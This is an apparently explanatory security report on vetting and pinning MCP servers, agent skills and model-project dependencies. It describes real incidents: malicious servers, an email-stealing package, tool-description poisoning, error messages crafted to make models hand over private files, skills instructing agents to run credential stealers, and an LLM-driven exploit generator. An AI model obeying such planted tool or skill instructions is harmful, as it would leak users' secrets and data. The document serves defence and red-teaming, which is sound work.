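Liu and colleagues examined 52 open-source language-model projects, which together used 482 different packages, including 94 from Python's standard library. Only 33 of the projects had a file that specified their dependencies. In 25 of those 33 (75.8%), the file allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability.

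Even among entries that specified an exact version, 19.8% named a vulnerable one. Among entries that allowed a range, 28.5% included a vulnerable version, but the two figures aren't equivalent because an installer normally chooses the newest version in the range, which may already contain the fix. With an exact entry, the installer always uses the named version, so any vulnerability in it remains until somebody edits the file.

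Marlow should therefore make its list from the packages installed on its server, not from the file of allowed versions. It could instead use a lock file with hashes, which fixes every package to an exact file.

Maintainers had released a corrected version before disclosure for 68.9% of the 890 vulnerabilities. They released one after disclosure for another 28%, with a median delay of 25 days, and the other 3.1% had no fix. But only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a change that addressed a vulnerability. When projects did update a package to address one, half of the updates came within 11 days of the corrected version.

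The nine may be an undercount, since Liu and colleagues searched for words such as "security" and "CVE" and would have missed a routine update that fixed a flaw. Many of the projects are also code that researchers released with a model and may not have planned to maintain. A commercial product should do better, but if Marlow's developers start from one of these repositories, they inherit its old versions and should update them before any staff use the assistant.

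TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the automation tool Ansible accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws, or 71%. A company that uses none of the three would therefore have far fewer alerts to deal with.

### Stale lists, forged lists and unreachable flaws

A bill of materials describes a system at one moment. Marlow's entry for the email server could be wrong the day after somebody writes it, because the start-up can add a tool or change a description without telling its customers. CISA acknowledges that hosted services change too often for the usual practice of one list per release, and suggests that customers could request current snapshots through an API. Few small suppliers are likely to offer that, so Marlow has to retrieve the server's current tool definitions and compare them with the saved ones.

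Lists can also be false, and Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers may forge an AI bill of materials. A digital signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since, but a malicious publisher can sign a false list with a genuine key. To check whether a list is complete, CISA suggests comparing it with the public source code or using tools that look for unlisted components in the finished program. Marlow could do this for the volunteer's database server, but not for the email server, because it never receives that server's code.

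A very detailed list can also help an attacker. Marlow's sample entry records that the email tool sends to any address without approval, which someone planning a theft would want to know. The company should share the list only with the people who need it.

Finally, a match between a component list and a CVE record doesn't show that an attacker can reach the flaw. Suppose the database server includes a package with a vulnerability in its image-processing code, but the server never handles images. A scanner would raise an alert anyway, and after enough alerts like this, people stop reading them. Suppliers can tell customers whether a flaw affects a particular product by publishing a statement in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format. The volunteer might not publish one, and if they did, Marlow would have to trust their judgement. Without a statement, installing the corrected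 version is usually quicker than proving that the old one is safe.

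## Reviewing an MCP server before connecting it

Suppose Marlow Freight's developers have found the volunteer's database server but have not connected it yet. Before they hand over the password to the customer records, somebody should check five things:

1. who publishes the server
2. whether its listing in a registry or marketplace is evidence of anything
3. what the code does when the server starts
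4. what a scanner reports
5. what the tool definitions tell the model

The tool definitions come last because the most reliable way to get them is to start the server, and a malicious server can cause harm as soon as it starts. Marlow can't read or scan the code of the start-up's email server, so the review depends on the publisher, the listing and the tool definitions.

### Who publishes the server

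A server's name and description are easy to copy. Straiker, a security company, describes attackers who copied a real MCP server for the Oura health-tracking ring and added malware. They listed fake accounts as contributors and submitted the copy to the marketplace MCP Market, where it appeared beside genuine servers. Straiker treated the real author's absence from the contributor list as proof of fraud, because an honest copy would normally credit the original author. Marlow's reviewer could check whether a server's contributor list includes the original author in a few minutes.

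A genuine registry entry can also end up pointing to somebody else's code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* examined 67,057 entries from six registries in mid-2025. In 212 of them, the link led to a GitHub account that no longer existed. GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days, so an attacker could take the name and publish a new server at the old address.

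Another 304 entries used the old name of a renamed GitHub account. GitHub redirects visitors to the new name unless somebody registers the old one and recreates the repository there. If an attacker did this, the registry would still show the original entry, but users would download the attacker's code. In total, the researchers found 516 entries that could be hijacked, about 1% of the 52,539 in the four registries that only link to code elsewhere. They did not count actual hijackings.

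A server from the correct account can still be unsafe, because someone else may have access to that account. The marketplace mcp.so published configuration examples from developers, and nine of 5,659 contained a GitHub access token. Five of the tokens still worked in July 2025, and anyone who copied one of those could have changed the code in its owner's real repository. When the researchers checked again, they found only one token, which had expired.

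A server's name doesn't reliably show whether it is official. On npm, the researchers found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only by a suffix such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers are probably honest, because MCP servers have no agreed naming convention. But a developer who half remembers a name could easily install a stranger's package, so it is safer to follow a link from the vendor's website.

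The reviewer should also check that somebody still maintains the server, particularly if a coding assistant suggested it. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents have been installing abandoned servers that appear in their training data, including ones with serious flaws that nobody is fixing.

### What a registry listing proves

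In the official MCP registry, the first part of a server's name shows how its publisher logged in. According to Model Context Protocol, a name such as `io.github.alice/weather-server` requires control of the GitHub account "alice". A company can instead use its web domain with the parts in reverse order, so the start-up's server might be called `example.mailwright/mail`. The company proves that it controls the domain by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file at a fixed address on its website. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules, also lists a check that the publisher owns the package named in the entry.

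A listing is therefore good evidence that the publisher controlled a particular account or domain when they logged in. It doesn't show who "alice" is or that anybody has reviewed the code.

The registry's founders knew about this gap. In 2025, Antanavicius, a maintainer, told the security company Socket that the project would leave source-code concerns to package registries such as npm. The maintainers postponed code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until after the first version. In July 2026, the registry still left the scanning of server code to others, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, and under its moderation policy users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation" (Model Context Protocol).

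By the end of November 2026, only an owner of a GitHub organisation could publish servers under the organisation's name. Previously, ordinary members could also publish servers under that name or overwrite existing ones. The stricter rule makes an organisation's name better evidence of who published a server, but it doesn't add any code review.

Anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry that hosts the code and open an issue on the MCP registry's GitHub page with a title beginning "Abuse report:" (Model Context Protocol). A report can protect later users, but Marlow could connect to the server before anyone reports it.

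Some catalogues take more precautions than the official registry. Docker (2025) pins each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to an exact version of the source code, and has announced automated audits and levels of publisher trust. Marlow's reviewer should find out which catalogue lists a server and what the catalogue's operator checks before relying on the listing.

### Marketplaces and their safety labels

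*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen et al., 2025) tested whether marketplaces would stop a suspicious server. The server's only tool appeared to fetch the weather. Its code contained a normal function called `get_weather_forecast` and, many blank lines below it, another called `get_weather_forcast`, with an "e" missing. The tool called the misspelt function, where a real attacker would have put harmful code. The researchers left that function harmless and explained in the README that the server simulated malicious behaviour.

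They submitted the server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. All three accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

This server contained no harmful actions for a scanner to detect, so the test can't show how the marketplaces would have handled real malware. But the README stated the server's purpose in plain English, and evidently nobody at the marketplaces acted on it. The marketplaces also stored only a link to the code on GitHub, so a publisher could have changed the code after receiving the label.

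Song and colleagues then built an imitation marketplace with 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning assistant. Most participants worked in software, research or security, or were students. They chose about three servers each, and 15 of the 20 (75%) chose at least one malicious server. Someone picking three servers at random would choose at least one malicious server about 71% of the time, so the participants did no better than chance.

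Warning the participants helped only a little. After the researchers told them that four servers were malicious, one person identified all four and eight identified none. Fourteen said that star ratings, verification badges and similar features could make them less careful.

Attackers already use marketplaces on a large scale. The security company Island found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories that posed as MCP servers or as "skills", which are add-on instructions for AI agents. They appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 MCP servers. Some of the servers used expired domains, and anyone who bought one could receive whatever users sent to it.

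### What the code does when the server starts

In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two malicious MCP servers on GitHub that posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The servers offered to check a user's trading volume and eligibility for token giveaways. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to copy a server from GitHub and configure an assistant such as Claude, Cursor or Cline to use it. The malware then ran as soon as the assistant started the server, before the model called any tools.

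A short piece of code attached to the server's main function started a hidden background task. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server installed its dependencies and, about 18 seconds after launch, downloaded an encrypted file containing a program that steals data. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) gives the file's size as roughly 10 MB. Another program watched the clipboard, and when the user copied a cryptocurrency wallet address, it substituted one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers.

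Those wallet addresses had received about $49,900 since February. This total does not measure victims' losses, and Apiiro did not publish the number of victims.

Most of the checks in Marlow's review would have missed these servers:

| Check | What a reviewer would have seen |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Busy projects with many followers. But 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories looked fake, and a bot had made 26,407 of 26,511 code changes |
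| Listing | No listing was necessary. In 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run, one of the attackers' repositories came first |
| Start-up code | A background task that began before any tool call |
| Package scanner | Nothing, because users copied the code straight from GitHub instead of installing a package |
| Tool definitions | No hidden instructions, because the attack did not need to deceive the model |

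An approval prompt would not have helped either, because hosts ask for approval before a tool call and the malware ran without needing a tool call. Reading the start-up code offered the best chance of noticing the attack.

For the volunteer's database server, this means following everything the program does before it waits for its first request. It needs to read its settings and connect to the database, but it has no obvious reason to download another program, start a background task or write files outside its own folder. The reviewer should read the package Marlow will install from PyPI as well as the code on GitHub, because the two can differ, as they did when attackers compromised Ultralytics.

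A reviewer can also miss a malicious function when reading the code, especially if someone has hidden it below a screen of blank lines. The reviewer should therefore also run the server on a disposable machine that has no real passwords or files, and record its network connections and new files for several minutes. A ten-second test would have ended before the fake exchange tools downloaded anything. Malware can wait for hours or stay inactive on a test machine, so an uneventful test doesn't prove that a server is safe.

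### What a scanner reports

Automated scanners can check thousands of servers in the time a person needs for one, but many of their warnings are wrong. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how many, starting with all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. GitHub had usable code for 14,353 of them (66.3%), and Kraishan searched this code for 31 text patterns associated with eight types of weakness.

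The scanner flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%) for at least one weakness and 1,599 (11.1%) for at least one of high severity. Kraishan then read 294 of the scanner's findings, 42 for each of the seven types that had produced any, and judged 165 of them (56%) to be real. The share varied greatly between types:

| Weakness | Severity | Servers flagged | Real findings in the sample | Estimated real cases |
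|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | High | 1,373 | 71% | 981 |
| Dependency without a fixed version | Low | 425 | 93% | 395 |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | Medium | 191 | 71% | 136 |
| Command injection | High | 152 | 17% | 25 |
| Permissions that are too broad | Medium | 127 | 24% | 30 |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | Medium | 99 | 38% | 38 |
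| Passes a user's credentials to another service | High | 98 | 79% | 77 |
| Overt tool poisoning | High | 0 | – | – |

The correction for command injection works as follows. Of the 42 findings that Kraishan read, seven were real, which is one in six, or 17%. If the same share holds for all 152 flagged servers, about 25 of them have the flaw:

*152 × 7/42 ≈ 25*

That is 0.18% of the scanned servers, not the 1.06% the scanner reported. Because the estimate is based on only 42 findings, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 46. The scanner performs badly here because a text pattern can detect that a program runs commands, but not whether an outsider's text reaches them. It is nearly always right about missing version numbers, which are visible in a single line.

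After the same correction for each type, about 7.6% of servers have a high-severity weakness. Most of these accept connections from any computer that can reach them or have authentication turned off, settings that developers often copy from templates. Of the servers that used SSE, an older way of connecting over the web that MCP has since retired, 44.2% had high-severity warnings, compared with 12.3% of those that used Streamable HTTP. This suggests reviewers should look more closely at servers that still use SSE.

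The 7.6% is a lower bound, because the correction removes false alarms but adds nothing for flaws the scanner missed. Kraishan also read 120 files without warnings and found real problems in two of them, a miss rate of 1.7%, which the paper describes as small. But the scanner searched 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed problems in about 4,000 of them. Both problems involved passing on a user's credentials. The scanner had flagged only 98 servers for that weakness, so it may be much more common than the table shows, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

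Kraishan labelled all the findings alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would disagree. Kraishan did write the rules beforehand and count doubtful cases as false alarms. Kraishan didn't run any of the servers, read at most 40 files from each repository, and had no code for a third of the registry. The missing third includes commercial servers with private code, such as Marlow's email server, and their rate could be higher or lower.

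Another scanner, MCPInspect, found 833 vulnerable servers in the study of the 67,057 registry entries. The researchers checked 41 of its results by hand and confirmed 37, or 90%. MCPInspect looks for dangerous code specifically within the functions that carry out tool calls, which probably explains some of the improvement over Kraishan's 56%. But the researchers also used their own standard for what counts as a real finding, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

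Marlow can use these results to decide how to treat a scanner's warnings. A developer can correct an unfixed dependency that a scanner reports. But five out of six command injection warnings from a pattern scanner may be wrong, so a developer should trace the input before rejecting the server. A clean report is weak evidence of safety, because none of Kraishan's eight types covers a server that deliberately downloads malware when it starts.

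### Whether popular servers are safer

Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and its number of warnings. But the most popular tenth of servers had the lowest share of high-severity warnings, at 7.5%, and the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6%. Kraishan suggests that these less popular servers may be visible enough for people to install them but not enough for anyone to review them.

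That explanation doesn't fit the data. Nearly half of the servers have no stars, so every server in the two least popular tenths has zero, and popularity can't explain a difference between them.

Popularity looks more useful for comparing similar servers. In a statistical model that controlled for the amount of code and the project's age, the odds of a high-severity warning were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. However, popular servers also tend to contain more code, which gives the scanner more to flag. Neither recent updates nor having a licence made a clear difference. Archived projects, which no longer accept changes, had about 1.5 times the odds of a warning.

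Together, these features explained only about 5% of the variation between servers. Stars are also easy to fake, and the attackers behind the exchange tools faked theirs. A reviewer with 20 candidate servers could reasonably use stars to decide which to read first, but not which to skip.

### Testing whether a flaw can be exploited

A pattern scanner reports code that looks dangerous. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, built a system that tries to demonstrate an actual attack:

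1. It traces each tool's inputs through the code and looks for a path to a dangerous function, such as one that runs commands, with no adequate check along the way.
2. It works out which tool contains that path.
3. A language model writes requests that might lead an assistant to call the tool with a harmful input, and the system tries them on a monitored copy of the server.
4. It revises the requests according to how far the input got, and reports a flaw only when an attack has a visible effect.

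The revisions are necessary because assistants often "correct" strange inputs. In one test, the assistant kept replacing the harmful input with an ordinary project number, and the system needed four rounds to find a request that worked.

The researchers ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 public repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE identifiers by the time they published. They also compared it with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

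| Scanner | Vulnerable servers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

This comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to types of flaw it doesn't cover, so the misses must be among the other 63 servers, of which it found 53, or 84%. That would still be the best result, because MCPSafetyScanner would have found only 75% even if all 47 of its successes were among those 63. Cisco's scanner was also at a disadvantage because it mainly checks tool descriptions, which don't reveal flaws in the code.

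VIPER-MCP takes about 15 minutes per server, so Marlow could run a tool like it on every server whose code it has. VIPER-MCP covers command injection, path traversal and requests to web addresses that an attacker chooses, in servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It doesn't cover SQL injection, one of the first flaws Marlow should look for in a database server. It also doesn't check authentication, the most common problem in Kraishan's results, or look for malware.

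The results depend on the language model that writes the attacks. The main comparison used GPT-5.4. With five smaller or older models, the best combination found flaws in 88 of the 130 servers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks, the system never found more than two, because the model usually refused.

### What the tool definitions say

The reviewer should save the server's complete tool definitions, including the description of every input field, because some hosts show users only a shortened version. Instructions to read files, mentions of passwords, requests to hide something from the user, and rules about other servers' tools are all reasons to stop.

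Overt tool poisoning appears to be rare. Kraishan's scanner found no cases in 14,353 servers, which gives an upper limit of 0.027% for its prevalence. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and the limit calculated from those is about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. The scanner also searched for known phrases, so it would miss instructions in unusual wording. Because it flagged no examples, Kraishan could not test how well it recognises poisoning.

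The study of 67,057 entries found suspicious tool descriptions in 18 servers. Researchers or teachers had published most of these servers as demonstrations.

Some of the others are hard to judge. The description of a tool for listing emails included an instruction to use a different tool, `mark_email_as_handled`, to clear messages from the inbox. The developer probably meant this to be helpful, but if another server offers a tool with the same name, the assistant might call the wrong one. A reviewer can't reject every description that contains an instruction, because the purpose of a description is to tell the model when to use a tool. It is more useful to check whether the instruction concerns only the server's own tools and the task the user requested.

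Tool definitions also don't show what a tool will return. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* describes an attack in which a tool is designed to fail and return an error message claiming that an input is missing, such as the contents of a private file. Across ten combinations of hosts and models from 2024 and 2025, these messages succeeded in about 88% of attempts on average, compared with 75% for poisoned descriptions, though each combination and type of attack was tested only five times. Syed and Yasaei, by contrast, found that hostile text succeeded far less often in tool outputs than in descriptions. Error messages may be unusually effective because models normally respond to them by supplying whatever is missing. A reviewer who has the code should therefore read its error messages too.

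### Why one review isn't enough

A review covers only the version examined, and MCP servers change often. Kraishan compared the published versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address.

In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Any rewritten description counts, even a corrected spelling mistake, so the figure measures how often a reviewer's notes become outdated rather than how often servers become dangerous.

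A more worrying change affected 370 servers (4.2%), which kept their names in the registry but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan believes most had simply changed hosting provider. But a rug pull would look the same in the registry, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server. If Marlow's host has the email server's old address in its configuration, it will keep contacting that address, even though somebody else could own it by then.

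Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Publishers may have made many of these early changes to fix mistakes in new entries, so a server that has been in the registry for months could be more stable.

Servers with silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity warning. Kraishan thinks the changes and the weaknesses may both come from careless development, so one doesn't necessarily cause the other. A reviewer can still treat silent changes as a warning sign and check for them quickly, without reading code, in the version history that the registry makes public.

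None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, the text that most affects the model, so a publisher can rewrite every definition without any visible change in the registry. Nobody can edit a version's record after publication, but the publisher can change the program on a remote server, so Marlow still has to compare the email server's current definitions with the saved ones.

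The volunteer's database server has a similar problem even though it runs on Marlow's own machine, because its launch command doesn't specify a version.

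## Pinning versions and noticing later changes

In September 2025, a developer added one line to an MCP server and began receiving copies of the email its users sent through it. The server, postmark-mcp, was an npm package that let an assistant send messages through the email service Postmark. The developer had copied Postmark's official code and published it under the same name. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 put the developer's address in the BCC field of every message.

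Koi, which sells software that looks for changes in how packages behave, flagged the new version. Users had little chance of noticing the change, because their messages still arrived and the assistant still received the usual confirmation. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without answering, but the installed copies kept running.

The clean versions had been available for only about two days before the change, although Koi's account suggests a long period of trust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week with a fifth in active use. The package had 1,643 downloads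 in total, and npm includes automated downloads in its count, so the number of victims is unknown.

The theft affected people whose configuration was set to install the latest version, which Errico and colleagues describe as common practice. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have protected them. But anyone who first installed the server on 18 September and pinned the version they received would have kept the malicious code, so the safety of a pinned version depends on how well it was reviewed beforehand.

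### What each pin leaves loose

An operator can pin several parts of an MCP server, and each pin leaves something free to change:

| What the operator pins | What can still change |
|---|---|
| The package's version | The packages it depends on |
| The whole dependency tree, through a lock file with hashes | Anything the program downloads while it runs |
| A container image, by its digest | Anything the program downloads while it runs |
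| A remote server's address | All the code behind the address, and possibly its owner |
| The tool definitions, by their hash | The code that carries out the tools, and their results |

A version pin has to name one exact version. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that attackers have published malware as patch releases, the smallest kind of update. A range that accepts only patches to version 1.2.3 would still have allowed those releases.

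A container image packages a program with the libraries it needs. Publishers label images with tags such as `latest` or `1.4`, but they can move a tag to a different image. A digest is a hash of the image, so it always identifies the same files. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends digests for this reason.

Marlow Freight can't pin the code of the start-up's email server, and others besides the start-up could change it. tianpan.co's *MCP Server Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a flaw in the registry Smithery that exposed login tokens with control over more than 3,000 hosted MCP servers. Someone with those tokens could have altered the servers without changing any customer's configuration.

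### Corelight's tests of a pinned server

Many operators who pin a server's version don't realise that its dependencies are still changing. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by Corelight, a network-security company, on an administrator's workstation in its lab. The configuration named one exact release of an MCP server and nobody edited it, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the cryptography library, a library for handling login tokens and the MCP SDK.

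The changes came from uvx, the same launcher that Marlow uses for the volunteer's database server. For one community server, the project had a lock file with hashes, but uvx ignored it and used the package's looser list of requirements. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whichever versions on PyPI met those requirements that day. It usually started the server from its cache instead of rebuilding, but Corelight still found 19 different builds of that one release there, about one every two days.

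In one week, the workstation's MCP servers had connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. Malicious code in any of the servers' dependencies would have had the same access.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry without pinning their versions. Some fetched them at every launch, and others only when somebody installed the server or built its image, which is less risky. The 35 are not a random sample, so the share among all MCP servers could be quite different.

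To stop the changes, Corelight pinned each of five servers to an exact version of its source code, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed program directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and each server's package list still matched the one from the day of installation.

The result is unsurprising, because no installer ran that could have replaced anything. Corelight compared package lists, so the test would not have revealed a server that downloaded extra code while running. For Marlow's database server, freezing means replacing the launcher in the configuration with the path of the installed program:

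```json
"database": {
  "command": "/opt/mcp/database/bin/shipments-db-server",
  "args": [],
  "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "..." }
}
```

Changing the old entry to `uvx shipments-db-server@1.4.2` would have fixed the volunteer's own code but left its dependencies loose.

### The chance of installing a hijacked release

Registries often remove a hijacked release within hours, so a server has to rebuild its environment at the wrong time to install one. Suppose that Marlow's server does so every 48 hours, and that a malicious version of one of its dependencies stays on PyPI for three hours. The chance that a rebuild falls within those three hours is:

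*3 ÷ 48 ≈ 6%*

This assumes that the timing of the rebuild is independent of the timing of the attack, that the server's requirements allow the malicious version, and that the installer picks it. The chance is higher if rebuilds and attacks both tend to happen during working hours.

The 6% chance applies to each incident. Over ten independent incidents of this kind, the chance of installing at least one malicious release is 1 − (1 − 3/48)¹⁰, or about 48%. A server that fetched its dependencies at every launch would be far more exposed. Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week, an average of almost once an hour. If a malicious release stayed up for longer than two days, every server on the 48-hour schedule would install it.

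If a rebuild installed a malicious release, Marlow would also keep running it from its cache for up to two days, even if PyPI removed it minutes later.

Some malware runs through an install script as soon as npm installs the package. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that version 12, planned for July 2026, would block dependencies' install scripts unless a project explicitly allows them. Blocking install scripts is much less useful against a malicious MCP server, because the host will start the program anyway. The malicious code in postmark-mcp, for example, ran when somebody sent an email.

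### Freezing against patching

Pinning also keeps a server from getting security fixes, although Archestra writes that it has "zero downside". When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have installed that day, and some of the 40 were security-sensitive.

A pinned server doesn't receive later security fixes. Suppose Marlow had pinned Anthropic's reference Git server to version 2026.1.14, which fixed the flaws described earlier. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes another way past the server's `--repository` restriction. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.10.28, so Marlow's pinned copy would still be vulnerable. Leaving the version out of the configuration doesn't guarantee the fix either, because uvx can keep using a cached copy until someone requests a newer one.

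Installing an update doesn't always fix a vulnerability. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) covers five flaws that the maintainers of the official TypeScript SDK disclosed on 20 October 2026. One could send a client's answers to a different client, and another made servers accept login tokens meant for other services. Servers that used only STDIO were unaffected. For three of the five flaws, developers had to change their own code or settings as well as install the new version, so an automatic updater alone would have left those three open.

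*In Defence of Lockfiles* (Nesbitt, 2026) agrees that people need to upgrade their dependencies but defends lock files. It answers the developer Mike McQuaid, who had suggested that lock files might have been a bad idea because of that need. With a lock file, two machines that install the same commit get the same packages, and a team can undo a bad update by restoring the previous file. A reviewer can also see every version change before accepting it. An urgent one-line fix to an application that nobody has touched for six months doesn't bring in six months of dependency changes.

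McQuaid's concern is reasonable, since many teams create a lock file and then forget it. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers often release a fix before the flaw is disclosed, so regular updates can protect a project from flaws that aren't yet public. But a team with a lock file can still update regularly by generating a new one on a schedule and testing it. The team then chooses when to change versions instead of leaving the timing to a launcher's cache.

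### Skills that turned malicious after their listing

Agents' add-on skills, like packages, can change after a review. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign against users of two AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. On 2 July 2026, an attacker using the account karli-paperclip copied Paperclip's public code into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July, the copied skills had appeared on skills.sh, a marketplace run by Vercel, and were still identical to the originals.

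On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide to the skills. The guide instructed agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys from the user's machine. That day the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

The main skill files described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read just the main files would not have seen the harmful command. Pinning a skill therefore means pinning every file it refers to. Even that would not have pinned the program the guide downloaded, which the attacker could replace at any time without editing the skill.

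Zenity Labs reported the campaign, and Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours, by 2 August. The marketplace had counted more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. That figure counts installs rather than people and includes some from before 11 July, so the number of victims is unknown.

### How long to wait before updating

One way to avoid malicious releases is to adopt new versions only after a fixed number of days, in the hope that somebody will find any malware first. Package managers such as pnpm and uv can enforce the delay automatically. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, and together with postmark-mcp they give a rough test of different waiting periods:

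| Malicious release | Time until a public warning or removal | 1-day wait | 7-day wait | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paperclip-ai, July 2026 | Under 1 hour | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| browser-use-headless, July 2026 | Under 2 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16, September 2025 | 9 days | Installed | Installed | Avoided |
| Changed Paperclip skills, July 2026 | 22 days | Installed | Installed | Installed |

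The figure for postmark-mcp counts up to 26 September, the date of OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages. Four cases are too few to choose an ideal waiting period, but they suggest that waiting a day or two is enough to avoid some malware on a closely watched registry, while even weeks may be too short elsewhere.

The operator should check the database again when the wait ends. Both PyPI packages recorded downloads until 26 July, up to 13 days after the first warning, so a public warning doesn't always stop installations immediately.

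A waiting period can still help if everybody adopts it, because scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears, whether or not anyone installs it. A common objection is that waiting works only if other people install the release first, so if everybody waited a week, the malware might go undetected for a week longer. The four cases don't support a strong version of this objection, since security researchers and automated scanners reported all of them. But an attacker can write malware that stays inactive during the wait.

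The more serious drawback is the delay in installing security fixes. Lbath and colleagues found that when attackers exploit a newly published flaw, they often start within days. A team that waited a week before installing every update would therefore often be late. It is safer to delay ordinary updates but install a fix immediately when a public advisory names the corrected version. The advisory should come from a vulnerability database, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in a malicious package's release notes.

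James Lagermann, who found the problem at Corelight, checks the MCP servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. This limits how long a frozen server stays exposed to a published flaw but doesn't help with flaws that have no record yet.

Reviewing every update takes more work. Errico and colleagues recommend a private registry that pins each server's version and repeats the full vetting for each new version. Docker uses two AI coding tools to examine the changes to each server in its catalogue, and a person then decides whether to accept them. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* advises keeping approved packages on an internal mirror and blocking direct downloads from the public internet. Even a launcher like uvx could then fetch only approved packages.

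Marlow has only two STDIO servers, so its developers could manage without a private registry. They could pin both, check them nightly against vulnerability databases, and read the changes before each update. Most changes to the volunteer's database server will be in its dependencies, and nobody at Marlow has time to read 60 packages, so a waiting period is more realistic for those than a review.

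### Signatures and build provenance

A digital signature on a package proves that the holder of a particular key approved that exact file. Build provenance is a signed record of which repository and source code version the file was built from, and which automated workflow built it. Marlow could use provenance to check that the database package on PyPI came from the repository its developers had reviewed.

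Neither proves that the code is safe. If the developer of postmark-mcp had signed version 1.0.16, the signature would have been perfectly valid.

Many registries now offer trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025. Previously, maintainers usually stored a long-lived access token, and anyone who stole it could publish in their name. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish the package. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish that expires within minutes. npm also adds provenance to the package automatically.

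GitHub warns that when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, an attacker may be publishing with stolen credentials. Endor Labs found 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages in a large npm attack in 2026. After the first wave, the attackers typically used stolen tokens and published without provenance. An installer that rejected updates without provenance could have blocked many of these later versions, at least for packages whose earlier versions had provenance.

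But malicious packages can have valid provenance. In the June 2026 compromise of Red Hat's npm packages, the attackers published from a throwaway branch, a temporary side copy of the code (Proulx, 2026). npm checked only the name of the workflow file, so it accepted that file on any branch. The provenance correctly recorded the branch, but nobody checked it. A useful rule for an installer would therefore specify the branch as well as the repository.

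The source code can also be a decoy. For paperclip-ai, the attacker's public repository contained a harmless-looking program, but the workflow downloaded and published a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. The identity check passed because the workflow had published the package. To detect this, a reviewer would have to read the workflow, or build the package from source and compare it with the published package.

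### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

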